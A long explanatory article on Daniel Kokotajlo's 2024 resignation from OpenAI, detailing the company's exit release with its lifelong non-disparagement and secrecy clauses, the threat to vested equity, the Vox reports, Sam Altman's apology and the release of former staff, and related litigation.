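# Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI and the dispute over its exit agreements

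## What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, 2019 to early 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI governance researcher who resigned in April 2024 from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally at least as capable as humans. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising OpenAI for life, although refusing put at risk equity he had already earned. A month later, Kelsey Piper (2024) made the terms public in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released most former staff from the ban.

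OpenAI says it aims to build AGI, and its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It began as a nonprofit. By the time of the dispute, it was a business worth about $80 billion, with a cap on investors' profits, and was ultimately controlled by the nonprofit. Under a later agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

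### Equity in a company without a stock market listing

Staff at private companies often accept a lower salary in return for a stake that could be worth millions if the company does well, according to Business Insider's coverage of the dispute. They can't sell that stake on the stock market, whereas staff at a listed company such as Google can sell the shares they receive as part of their pay. At OpenAI, the stake often made up most of a person's expected pay.

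Such a stake vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in stages. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set out the usual timetable for the holding company behind staff equity. Nothing vested until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant did. The rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the following three years, so someone who left after exactly two years had earned half. Departing employees in the industry normally lose their unvested equity but keep what has vested, which they tend to regard as they would salary already in the bank.

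In 2024 OpenAI's equity consisted of profit participation units, which were claims on profits rather than ordinary shares. The first page of the holding company's agreement carried a warning that the company might never make a profit. Holders could not freely sell their units, because OpenAI treats any transfer of its equity without its written consent as void. One former employee recalled that the company had refused to let staff donate units or give them to a colleague.

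That left the tender offer, in which a private company arranges for current and former staff to sell their stakes. Fortune (2024) described one from December 2024, in which the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share. Roughly 400 current and former employees stood to benefit, by up to $4 million each on average. Anyone OpenAI excluded from such sales would still own their units, but in practice could turn them into money only through a buyout by OpenAI or a share of profits that might never come.

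### The letter and the release

The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who resigned that year began with a routine letter about their last day of work, their health insurance and the return of their laptop. Among these items was a sentence stating that anyone with vested equity units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them.

The agreement, headed "General Release", had 25 numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, the employee would receive units that had already vested in return for signing. The agreement offered no severance payment or new equity, and paragraph 2 confirmed that the employee would receive nothing else.

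In return, the employee gave up nearly every legal claim against OpenAI that arose before signing, including claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers. A general release ordinarily does this. The employee could still file a charge with a government agency or help with its investigation, but waived any resulting money.

The agreement also contained terms that had little to do with settling claims. Under paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI or its officers, directors, investors and staff to any third party, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The paragraph had no end date and no exception for true statements. It did allow employees to comply with court orders and to exercise rights that the law does not let people sign away, including the right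 under US labour law to act together with colleagues.

Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement secret "now and forever". The employee could discuss its terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and was liable if any of them disclosed those terms. Outsiders therefore could not know whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI was content or had signed an agreement not to criticise it.

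Under paragraph 11, a former employee who broke the promises of silence was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. OpenAI could also seek a court order, its legal fees and the return of the equity, so employees who signed could still lose their units. The paragraph listed "non-competition" among the obligations whose breach would trigger these remedies, though nothing in the release expressly prohibited competing.

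The ban on criticism was separate from the duty of confidentiality, and removing the ban would leave that duty in place. Staff had already accepted confidentiality on joining, and paragraph 12 repeated it in broad terms, defining "proprietary information" to include strategies, forecasts, staffing and even "philosophies". Confidentiality obligations are common in the technology industry and cover what a person learned inside the company. The non-disparagement clause also banned criticism that used no private information, such as a blog post based only on newspaper reports and OpenAI's own announcements. A former employee who now works on testing AI models drew this distinction in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, and considered confidentiality the larger obstacle to criticism of AI companies on safety grounds.

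### Why staff did not see it coming

The papers that staff signed on joining OpenAI included the requirement to sign an agreement on leaving, but they mentioned only a "general release", so a close reader could reasonably expect a waiver of claims and nothing more. The former employee quoted above, who had signed the agreement on leaving, was "pretty sure" of never having considered that OpenAI might take back vested equity or block its sale.

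The holding company's agreement was just as brief about the release's contents. It required a general release of claims on "all matters relating to the Company" up to the person's departure. Most importantly, the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The agreement protected only a few of the person's rights from the release, such as the right to distributions that OpenAI had wrongly failed to pay and the right to bring claims over anything that happened after the departure.

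The release requirement can be read narrowly or broadly. If "general release" has its ordinary legal meaning, OpenAI could insist on a waiver of claims, but staff were free to strike out the ban on criticism. On the broad reading, the original grant let OpenAI add nearly any term it liked and cancel the units of anyone who objected. The narrow reading is more natural, but a departing employee who wrote and submitted a plain waiver would still have needed OpenAI to find it "acceptable".

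### The company's hold over the equity

OpenAI had three levers over a departing employee's units, and all of them rested on the holding company's agreement, which Altman had signed.

Under the agreement's bluntest provision, a departing employee who did not sign a release within 60 days would have their units "cancelled and reduced to zero", effective from the day they left. They would also have to pay back any profits distributed since then.

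OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff less openly, by excluding them from tender offers. The holding company's manager, itself an OpenAI entity, decided when a sale took place, at what price, how many units people could sell and who could take part. OpenAI used this power as leverage in at least one case, documented in Piper's second Vox report, of 22 May 2024. After a former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his units and sent new papers warning that anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI could carry out that threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. When Piper asked about the tactic, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect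 this to change.

OpenAI's remaining source of leverage was a set of clauses that reserved decisions to its "sole and absolute discretion". Under one of them, the company could wipe out a former employee's vested equity only if it had a ground beyond the end of employment for removing the person from the holding company, such as misconduct or a good-faith finding that continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company". Vox described the clause more broadly, as allowing OpenAI to wipe out the vested equity of any employee it dismissed. The limit offered little reassurance to someone planning to criticise OpenAI in public, since the company would decide what was adverse to its interests. Another clause let OpenAI buy out a former employee's units at any time for their fair market value. The person would have received what the units were then worth but lost any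 future gains, which could be the main reason to keep units in a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

No public account names anyone whose vested units OpenAI cancelled for refusing to sign, and the company has consistently denied doing so. The threat of losing equity still put pressure on staff because they believed OpenAI might carry it out.

### Seven days to sign

The holding company's agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the last substantive paragraph of the release made it void if they did not sign within seven. In two cases that Vox reviewed, people had a week to find a lawyer, understand a dense contract and make a decision that could involve millions of dollars.

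In the spring of 2024, one departing employee asked for another week to sign and was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that "we're just doing things by the book". Under paragraph 9 of the release, employees declared that they were signing voluntarily and without duress, and that they had either consulted a lawyer or chosen not to.

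Most people gave in and signed, according to Vox, but the total number is uncertain. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* put it at possibly more than 500, but that figure came from a list of known former staff, several of whom replied that they had never signed. Some had left before any equity vested, and OpenAI seems not to have offered the agreement to everyone.

OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement promise since at least 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit and had no equity to give. Refusing to sign then meant giving up nothing they had earned, and a person who worked there that year confirmed that the exit agreement contained no threat to equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged in a message to staff that the equity provision dates from 2019. After that, departing staff who refused to sign could lose equity worth more than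 years of salary.

### Whether the agreement would have held up

In a contract, each side must give something in return for the other's promise, which lawyers call consideration. OpenAI's release was weak on this point because it offered departing employees only what they already had. A company cannot ordinarily use wages an employee has already earned as consideration for a new promise, and vested equity seems much the same.

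OpenAI could argue that the grant papers had made the units conditional on a release from the start, so employees did not yet own them outright and received something of value by being allowed to keep them. This is a fair defence of the waiver of claims, which the papers had announced. It is a much weaker defence of the lifelong ban on criticism and the promise to keep that ban secret, because a new recruit could not have learned of either from the phrase "general release".

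Labour law offered another way to challenge the agreements. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects the right of private-sector employees to organise, severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. The decision does not apply to supervisors, as IT Brew's *Sam Altman 'genuinely embarrassed' by OpenAI's ultra-restrictive NDAs* pointed out, so it would not have helped team leaders, who often have the most to disclose. OpenAI's release also exempted rights under labour law from its non-disparagement clause. Those rights protect employees who act together over their working conditions, but it is far from clear whether they would protect a researcher who warns the public about the dangers of AGI.

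Piper consulted four experts in employment law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Her comment concerns how far OpenAI had departed from normal practice and does not settle whether the contract was valid. The former employee who works on AI testing reported legal advice that "the whole agreement is unlikely to be enforceable", especially if OpenAI tried to punish true and reasonable statements. This account of the advice is second-hand and omits the lawyer's reasoning, though it fits the problem with consideration.

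Neither Vox nor the former staff who discussed the agreement in 2024 cited a court decision on it. The contract made such a decision unlikely, because in paragraph 20 both sides gave up their right to a judge and jury and agreed to take disputes to a private arbitrator in San Francisco County, with courts available mainly for injunctions. The arbitrator was to make the loser pay the winner's legal costs wherever the law allowed, so even a former employee with a good case would have risked a great deal of money by pursuing it.

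People also disagreed about how much the agreement prohibited. Besides the ban on disparagement, paragraph 14 contained a promise "not to interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted this as ruling out almost anything that might harm the business or lower its value, and raised concerns about signatories who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI for a living. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been under one of the agreements, thought this was a serious misreading and that the clause was meant to stop people from poaching OpenAI's business relationships. The wording favours Hilton, since it refers to relationships with particular groups and not to the company's value or prospects. His objection was added to the post, which concedes that he might be right but notes that "interference"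 in contracts can have a wide meaning.

Hilton also doubted that OpenAI would ever have sued, because enforcing such a contract against a critic would have looked terrible. He thought the important question was how constrained people felt. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. Hilton thought some might have signed without noticing the clause. The former employee who had received legal advice did not recall ever worrying about damages, but believed that signing had probably had some effect anyway, because someone who hopes to be trusted with confidential information wants a reputation for honoring agreements.

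## Kokotajlo's resignation and refusal to sign, April 2024

Kokotajlo, who had trained as a philosopher, joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he now directs, describes his work at OpenAI as scenario planning. In 2021 he had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that imagined the next five years of AI. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Patel that he had meant the post to continue through the arrival of AGI. He said he deleted the last chapter because, by 2027 in his story, AI had begun to automate its own development, and he was too uncertain about what would follow.

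In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. He brought that date forward as he saw how quickly AI was improving, according to a New York Times article of 4 June 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald. The shift began before OpenAI hired him. He told the columnist Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had convinced him that AGI would probably come in his lifetime and maybe within the decade.

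When he resigned, Kokotajlo thought there was about an even chance that OpenAI and its rivals had only three years or so to prepare for AGI. By June 2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. At the start of 2026, his median estimate for AGI was in the 2030s.

### Why he lost confidence in OpenAI

Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI hoping it would put much more into safety research as its systems became more capable. In a public statement on 4 June 2024, he wrote that "OpenAI never made this pivot" and that people started resigning when they realised this. The blogger thezvi reproduced the statement in full in *OpenAI #8*.

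Kokotajlo had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources guarding against the risks of AI instead of charging ahead to improve the models. By Kokotajlo's account in the NZ Herald, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. The article does not include Altman's account of the conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded to the article with a general statement that the company was proud of its safety record.

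His most concrete complaint concerned the deployment safety board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft meant to review new models for major risks before release. He said such safeguards rarely slowed anything down. His example was from 2022, when Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft ran the tests without the board's approval. The board then learned of them through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users and, he said, did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the product more widely.

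Microsoft denied this in June 2024. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4-based technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Kokotajlo's information about the missing approval was second-hand, and Shaw was speaking for the accused company. Shaw's denial did not address the broader charge that the board seldom held up a release.

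Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the Bing story as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. It suggested that one reason was the agreements former staff had signed, which kept them from saying more. Kokotajlo presented his resignation mainly as a prediction about how OpenAI would act when the stakes were much higher, so the criticism has less force than it would against an accusation of wrongdoing. Such a prediction rests on a general impression of a company and its leaders, which is hard to document or refute.

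In the email telling his team that he was leaving, Kokotajlo wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote, adding that he feared they were "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quoted a similar line from his LessWrong page, where he said he had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI".

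A year later, he told Douthat that he did not think OpenAI was "dispositionally on track" to make the right decisions about two dangers. People might lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, or a few people might keep control and use it to rule as dictators. The second danger would exist even if the technology worked exactly as its builders intended, so more safety research alone would not have satisfied him.

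Other departures give his account some support. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on the risks of powerful models, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In August, Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term AI risks had left over the preceding months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That is his own estimate, and some of them may have left for other reasons. Leike's complaint is stronger evidence because he had run much of the work that Kokotajlo wanted OpenAI to expand.

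### The refusal

When Kokotajlo left, OpenAI gave him its standard exit papers, which included a lifelong ban on criticizing the company. He wrote in June 2024 that the papers and his exchanges with the company made clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. Vox later published some of his emails with the company.

Kokotajlo and his wife discussed the decision for a while, talked to friends and took legal advice. He told Patel that one argument for signing was very powerful: OpenAI would never actually sue him, so he could sign, keep the money and publish his criticism anyway. He imagined that many former colleagues had reasoned this way. He also knew of several friends who had signed on their last day without reading all the papers, where the warning about equity was at the top and the ban on criticism was a couple of pages later.

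Kokotajlo did not know the law or whether the agreement was standard practice. He has since heard that non-disparagement agreements are fairly common in the technology industry, although companies more often offer a bonus for signing one. He expected a small news story and some sympathy from people who work on AI safety. "I was so afraid during that whole process," he said. He most feared breaking the law by accident.

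He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. The company accepted his decision, he wrote, and they parted ways. His wider objection, set out in a June statement, was that the public relied on AI companies to govern themselves because there was little or no outside oversight, and that researchers were "some of the only people in a position to warn the public". An agreement that silences researchers therefore harms the public, which had no say in it.

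In a LessWrong discussion that the user simeon_c started shortly before the Vox story, Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". He was also a bit scared of media attention.

Kokotajlo took on no new obligations by refusing to sign, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still prevented him from supporting his criticism with the company's private information. Such obligations can discourage people from sharing even information they don't cover. One participant in the discussion had met many former AI company staff and others who shared almost nothing about an organisation because the legal ambiguity made them uncomfortable. Another pointed out that if Kokotajlo had signed the exit agreement, he could not have stated his reason for quitting.

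### What he stood to lose

Kokotajlo valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to the NZ Herald. On LessWrong he said that it was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Together, these figures imply that the family had at most about $2 million, and that losing the equity would have left them with at most about $0.3 million.

TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put the equity at about $2 million. If that was 85% of the total, the family had about $2.35 million, including $0.35 million in other assets. Estimates were bound to differ because the units had no open market, but the difference between these two barely changes the family's position.

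Kokotajlo's June statement refers explicitly to vested equity. This contradicts one LessWrong participant's guess that he had been describing unvested equity, which he would have lost simply by resigning.

Even so, he did not think his family faced hardship. He told Patel that after two years at OpenAI he had "plenty of money" and that the equity made basically no difference to how well they lived. He also saw less reason to keep it because he expected AI to transform the world by the end of the decade and doubted that extra money was what he would most want afterwards.

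### Whether he lost the equity

Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong of "the equity I gave up", and some accounts of his resignation use similar words. He did accept the loss, but OpenAI dropped its threat before the deadline. The 60 days ran from his departure in April, so the deadline fell between 31 May and 29 June. On 23 May, at least eight days before the deadline, OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed.

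Going by these dates, Kokotajlo had never lost his units, though simeon_c later credited Piper's reporting, in a LessWrong post, with making OpenAI "give back" the units. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked with Kokotajlo on the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, was more accurate in telling Patel that Kokotajlo had "attempted to sacrifice millions of dollars".

It is less clear what happened to the units afterwards. According to one second-hand account, Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still had them. In the interview with Patel, he implied that OpenAI had backed down in his case, but he did not say whether he had kept or sold the units. No public first-hand statement from him on this is known. The memo's promise not to cancel units did not by itself guarantee that he could sell them.

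Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired shortly before Kokotajlo left, does seem to have lost his equity. According to thezvi, who relied on Aschenbrenner's own account, OpenAI fired him just before his first equity would have vested. The company offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Kokotajlo told Patel that OpenAI had a stronger legal position in that case because it was offering Aschenbrenner something he did not yet own. He assumed this was why the company had felt no need to reverse its decision.

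### Freedom to speak or money to donate

simeon_c had opened the LessWrong discussion by asking whether funders of AI safety work could repay part of what Kokotajlo had lost, to reward him and encourage others to refuse. Another participant thought it might be better to fund a lawsuit. A court ruling that OpenAI could not take back vested equity would reassure all its former employees, including those who never heard of a compensation fund. Someone who had favoured compensation came to see legal action as a slightly better use of the money, but would still have paid for both.

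Kokotajlo replied that his family was doing fine and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. This led to the question of whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good the money could have done, if he would otherwise have spent it altruistically.

The strongest argument for refusing concerned the work he might do next. One participant argued that a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety, and especially from policy work. The participant thought Kokotajlo had a decent chance of doing such work and that few others were suited to it, and so would have been "very surprised" if refusing had not been worth the cost.

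The same participant had initially objected to non-disclosure agreements too, which drew a sharp reply from someone who had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk. Those agreements covered only what the signer had learned on each occasion. The signer considered non-disparagement agreements far worse, and thought that a secret one should disqualify people from jobs in which others might take their silence about a company as a good sign. The two largely agreed about non-disparagement, which was the promise Kokotajlo had refused to make.

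The participants did not estimate how much good either choice would do. A donation would probably have been worth less than $1.7 million, because OpenAI restricted selling units or giving them away.

Kokotajlo had expected little attention, and if he had been right, a large donation might well have done more good than speaking freely. Instead, his refusal to sign made people more willing to believe him. Alexander told Patel that it was hard to trust anyone in AI because they all had so much money invested in the hype. He saw Kokotajlo's choice as an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence", and it helped persuade him to work on *AI 2027*. The refusal also helped set off the news coverage that led OpenAI to release most of its former staff from the ban, a benefit Kokotajlo had not foreseen.

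## The Vox reports, Altman's apology and the release of former staff, May 2024

Kokotajlo's refusal had drawn little attention outside LessWrong when two far better-known colleagues left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, resigned and Jan Leike followed within hours. They had co-led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than humans.

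Sutskever wrote in a friendly farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote only "I resigned." For several days outsiders wondered whether OpenAI had forced the two men out, whether they were protesting against a secret project, or whether their departures were a delayed result of the previous November, when the board had fired Altman but failed to keep him out. Former staff, who might have known, said almost nothing. On the morning of Friday 17 May, Leike explained his resignation in the posts that criticised OpenAI's safety culture. The same day, Piper published her first report, which attributed the silence of former staff to the exit agreement.

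The agreement cannot explain all of that silence. Leike criticised OpenAI publicly within days of resigning, and confidentiality obligations would have kept most former staff from describing internal disputes anyway.

### From the first report to the memo

OpenAI had not answered Piper's request for comment when her report appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson sent her a statement saying that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people left without signing. Her sources close to OpenAI took this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

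That spring, OpenAI was still telling departing staff in writing that they had to sign a release to keep their units. In its reply, OpenAI did not say whether this had been a bluff or whether it would have cancelled the units of those who refused, in which case the statement announced a new policy.

Altman responded on X on Saturday 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so from people who refused to sign, adding that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He acknowledged that what he called the company's previous exit documents had a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and said OpenAI was already changing the language. He wrote that the provision should never have been there and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he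 wrote.

Altman apologised for the threat to equity but not for asking people to promise lifelong silence, and he did not mention OpenAI's power to keep former staff out of tender offers.

On Wednesday 22 May, Altman took questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, alongside Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) described the meeting, citing an unnamed person familiar with it. Vox published Piper's second report that day and reproduced key documents in full. By the evening OpenAI had given Vox a much broader statement, which said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers and releasing former employees from existing ones. The company said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. It sent its memo to former staff on 23 May.

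Kwon said that OpenAI had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible. Even so, the company expanded its offer to former staff as more information became public. On Saturday they had a promise about their equity, but they didn't get one about their freedom to speak until the day the documents came out.

### Whether "never clawed back" was true

No evidence has emerged to contradict Altman's claim that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity. But most departing staff signed the agreements under threat of losing their units, so OpenAI had no reason to cancel them. The claim could also still be true if OpenAI had shut people out of tender offers, as it had threatened to do to one man.

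Kokotajlo's case could not have disproved the claim either, because his 60 days had not run out when Altman posted on 18 May. OpenAI could have intended to cancel his units in June and still truthfully said that it had never cancelled anyone's.

The promise about the future was also narrower than "full stop" suggests, because it covered only cancellation. Piper called on OpenAI to commit to letting people sell their equity whether or not they had signed a document or criticised the company. In *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, noted that OpenAI also claimed a right to buy units back at fair market value, which it officially put at $0. A buyout at that price would have had the same effect as cancellation. He doubted that OpenAI would get away with it, and the company would have struggled to defend a price of zero after a February sale by employees that,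 according to Bloomberg, valued it at $86 billion.

### What the executives had signed

Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to reconcile with the documents. The holding company's agreement, which included a provision for cancelling units, was dated 10 April 2023. Piper found three signatures approving it, all of them Altman's.

Altman's signature shows that he approved the agreement on OpenAI's behalf, and it makes him responsible for the contents. It does not show that he read every clause of a long technical document, remembered this one a year later, or knew what his staff were writing to people who resigned. The agreement mentioned only a general release of claims, so even a careful reader would not have learned from it that OpenAI was using the release to ban criticism. But such a reader would have learned that departing staff could lose vested units, which Altman said he had not known.

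The other executives' signatures were on the exit papers. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, signed the letter that told people in one plain sentence to sign a release if they wanted to keep their units. Lightcap signed the release. Either man might have let staff put his name on a standard form he never reread. That would clear him of deceit, but it would mean he had paid little attention to papers that could cost a colleague millions of dollars.

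Mowshowitz found it implausible that the executives had not known, because lawyers do not add such an unusual clause to a company's documents without consulting anyone. Someone who writes employment agreements for a living told him that a non-disparagement promise was a normal condition of receiving equity. If so, executives might not have noticed the ban on criticism. They seem much less likely to have missed the cancellation of vested equity, since people in the industry regard such equity as already theirs.

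*OpenAI Fallout* also argues that Altman cannot have believed that former employees were all promising silence for nothing. This assumes he knew about the promises. The belief would not have been absurd, either, because OpenAI had obtained the same kind of promise in 2017 from people who had no equity to lose.

In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote of the problem, "The team did catch this ~month ago", and took the blame for how long it had lasted. That puts the discovery around the second half of April. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had dated the discovery to February and the first revisions to April. Yet Piper obtained exit papers dated 29 April that carried Lightcap's signature and still contained the restrictive terms. Kwon's date is loose enough that the discovery could just have come after those papers, but a February discovery would have come well before them. In either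 case, documents that Altman called "previous" on 18 May had been in use less than three weeks earlier.

Piper asked OpenAI whether the clauses had got into the holding company's agreement without Altman's knowledge and, if so, how. Kwon did not answer directly but apologized for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us". OpenAI also did not answer her question about whether Altman's statements contradicted his signature.

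Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. Piper wrote more cautiously that they complicated the executives' claims. Her reading is better because the documents show that Altman formally approved a power to cancel vested units, but not whether he ever thought about it.

### Markov's declaration and the Musk trial

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, took the harsher view in an April 2025 court declaration, calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how involved he was. Goldman (2025) described the filing in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was suing the company and Altman for betraying its nonprofit mission. The twelve, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, wanted the judge to consider their own account of that mission.

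Markov based his charge on an all-hands meeting, according to Futurism. Altman told staff there that he had not known the clause existed, and immediately afterwards Vox published documents showing that he had signed off on it. The meeting may well have been the one on 22 May. Markov adds that Altman repeated his denial to employees in person. He seems to have concluded that the denial was a lie from the same signature that Vox had published.

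Markov had moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, but told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, but said that its nonprofit would remain in place and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. In her order, which a forum user called TFD quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, she wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues before her. She did not decide whether Markov was right.

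The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and Altman testified. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), Molo spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge wanted him to move on. Molo brought up testimony by Sutskever and by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2024, that they had thought Altman dishonest. The reporters' notes on Altman's testimony include no question about the exit agreements, and no sworn statement by Altman on what he knew of them has come to light.

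The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not see a former OpenAI executive's posts of 17 May 2024 about why he left. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) excluded them as hearsay. The order does not name the executive, but the date and description fit Leike. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which did not decide whether Altman had been honest.

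### What the release said

In the memo of 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units and acknowledged that former staff "may have been informed" of a requirement to sign, although OpenAI itself had told them this in writing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from the ban on disparaging it.

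The release did not cover people who had a mutual clause, under which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper named Sutskever as one of them and thought that the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it, were probably others. The exception has a rationale, because these people had received a promise in return for their own, while most departing staff had received nothing for theirs. But they were among the best-informed people ever to leave OpenAI, and the public still could not tell whether they had no criticism to make or had promised not to make it.

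For everyone else, the effect depended on the wording. A release ends a promise, whereas a statement that OpenAI does not intend to enforce it leaves the promise in place and allows the company to change its mind. OpenAI said publicly that it was "releasing" former employees, but its messages to individuals varied. It told at least one recipient that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". It did release a person who had worked there in 2017, but only from the non-disparagement clause and a non-solicitation clause, which typically bars former staff from recruiting colleagues.

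OpenAI's email to the former employee who works on AI testing said it would release this person from both clauses in the exit agreement and did not intend to enforce similar clauses in other documents. The recipient was unsure of the email's legal status, because the agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. Mowshowitz had similar doubts, because former staff had given nothing in return for the new promise and it was unclear whether the sender had the authority to make it.

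These doubts are reasonable, but they probably overstate the danger. Courts often hold a company to a written promise that someone has reasonably relied on, and OpenAI had made this promise to the press as well as to the people concerned. A former employee who criticised the company after receiving the memo would have had a strong defence. The remaining risks were the legal costs of mounting that defence and retaliation that the memo did not cover, such as through OpenAI's control of share sales.

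### How many people OpenAI released

Shortly after the memo, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reported that only five of the more than 500 people who might have signed had publicly confirmed their release. Seven others, including Kokotajlo, had said the terms did not apply to them. The post concluded that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone.

The post invited former staff who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so, which would make the silence of others a stronger sign that they were not free to. It borrowed the idea from companies that receive secret government demands for customer data. Some of them publish a notice that they have never received such a demand and remove it if one arrives.

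The count was a poor measure of the release because it recorded only public announcements. Many people did not want to discuss their old contract in public, and some thought they were not allowed to. The person from 2017 wanted to acknowledge the release but noticed that the promise to keep the agreement secret was still in force. Saying "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement" would have revealed that the agreement existed, so this person spoke only after getting the company's permission to disclose it. The emails saying that OpenAI did not intend to enforce any of the agreement presumably covered the secrecy clause too, but a cautious recipient might not have wanted to rely on that.

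Piper had better evidence, because former staff could talk to her in confidence. She wrote in the same discussion that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had widely retracted the contract. About half a dozen people who had spoken to her before the memo all later told her that OpenAI had released them, as did many others. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except where the clause was mutual. Those who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it, but OpenAI released them if they asked. She also thought that secretly keeping a large group bound by the contract would have been unpopular, hard to hide and of little use to OpenAI.

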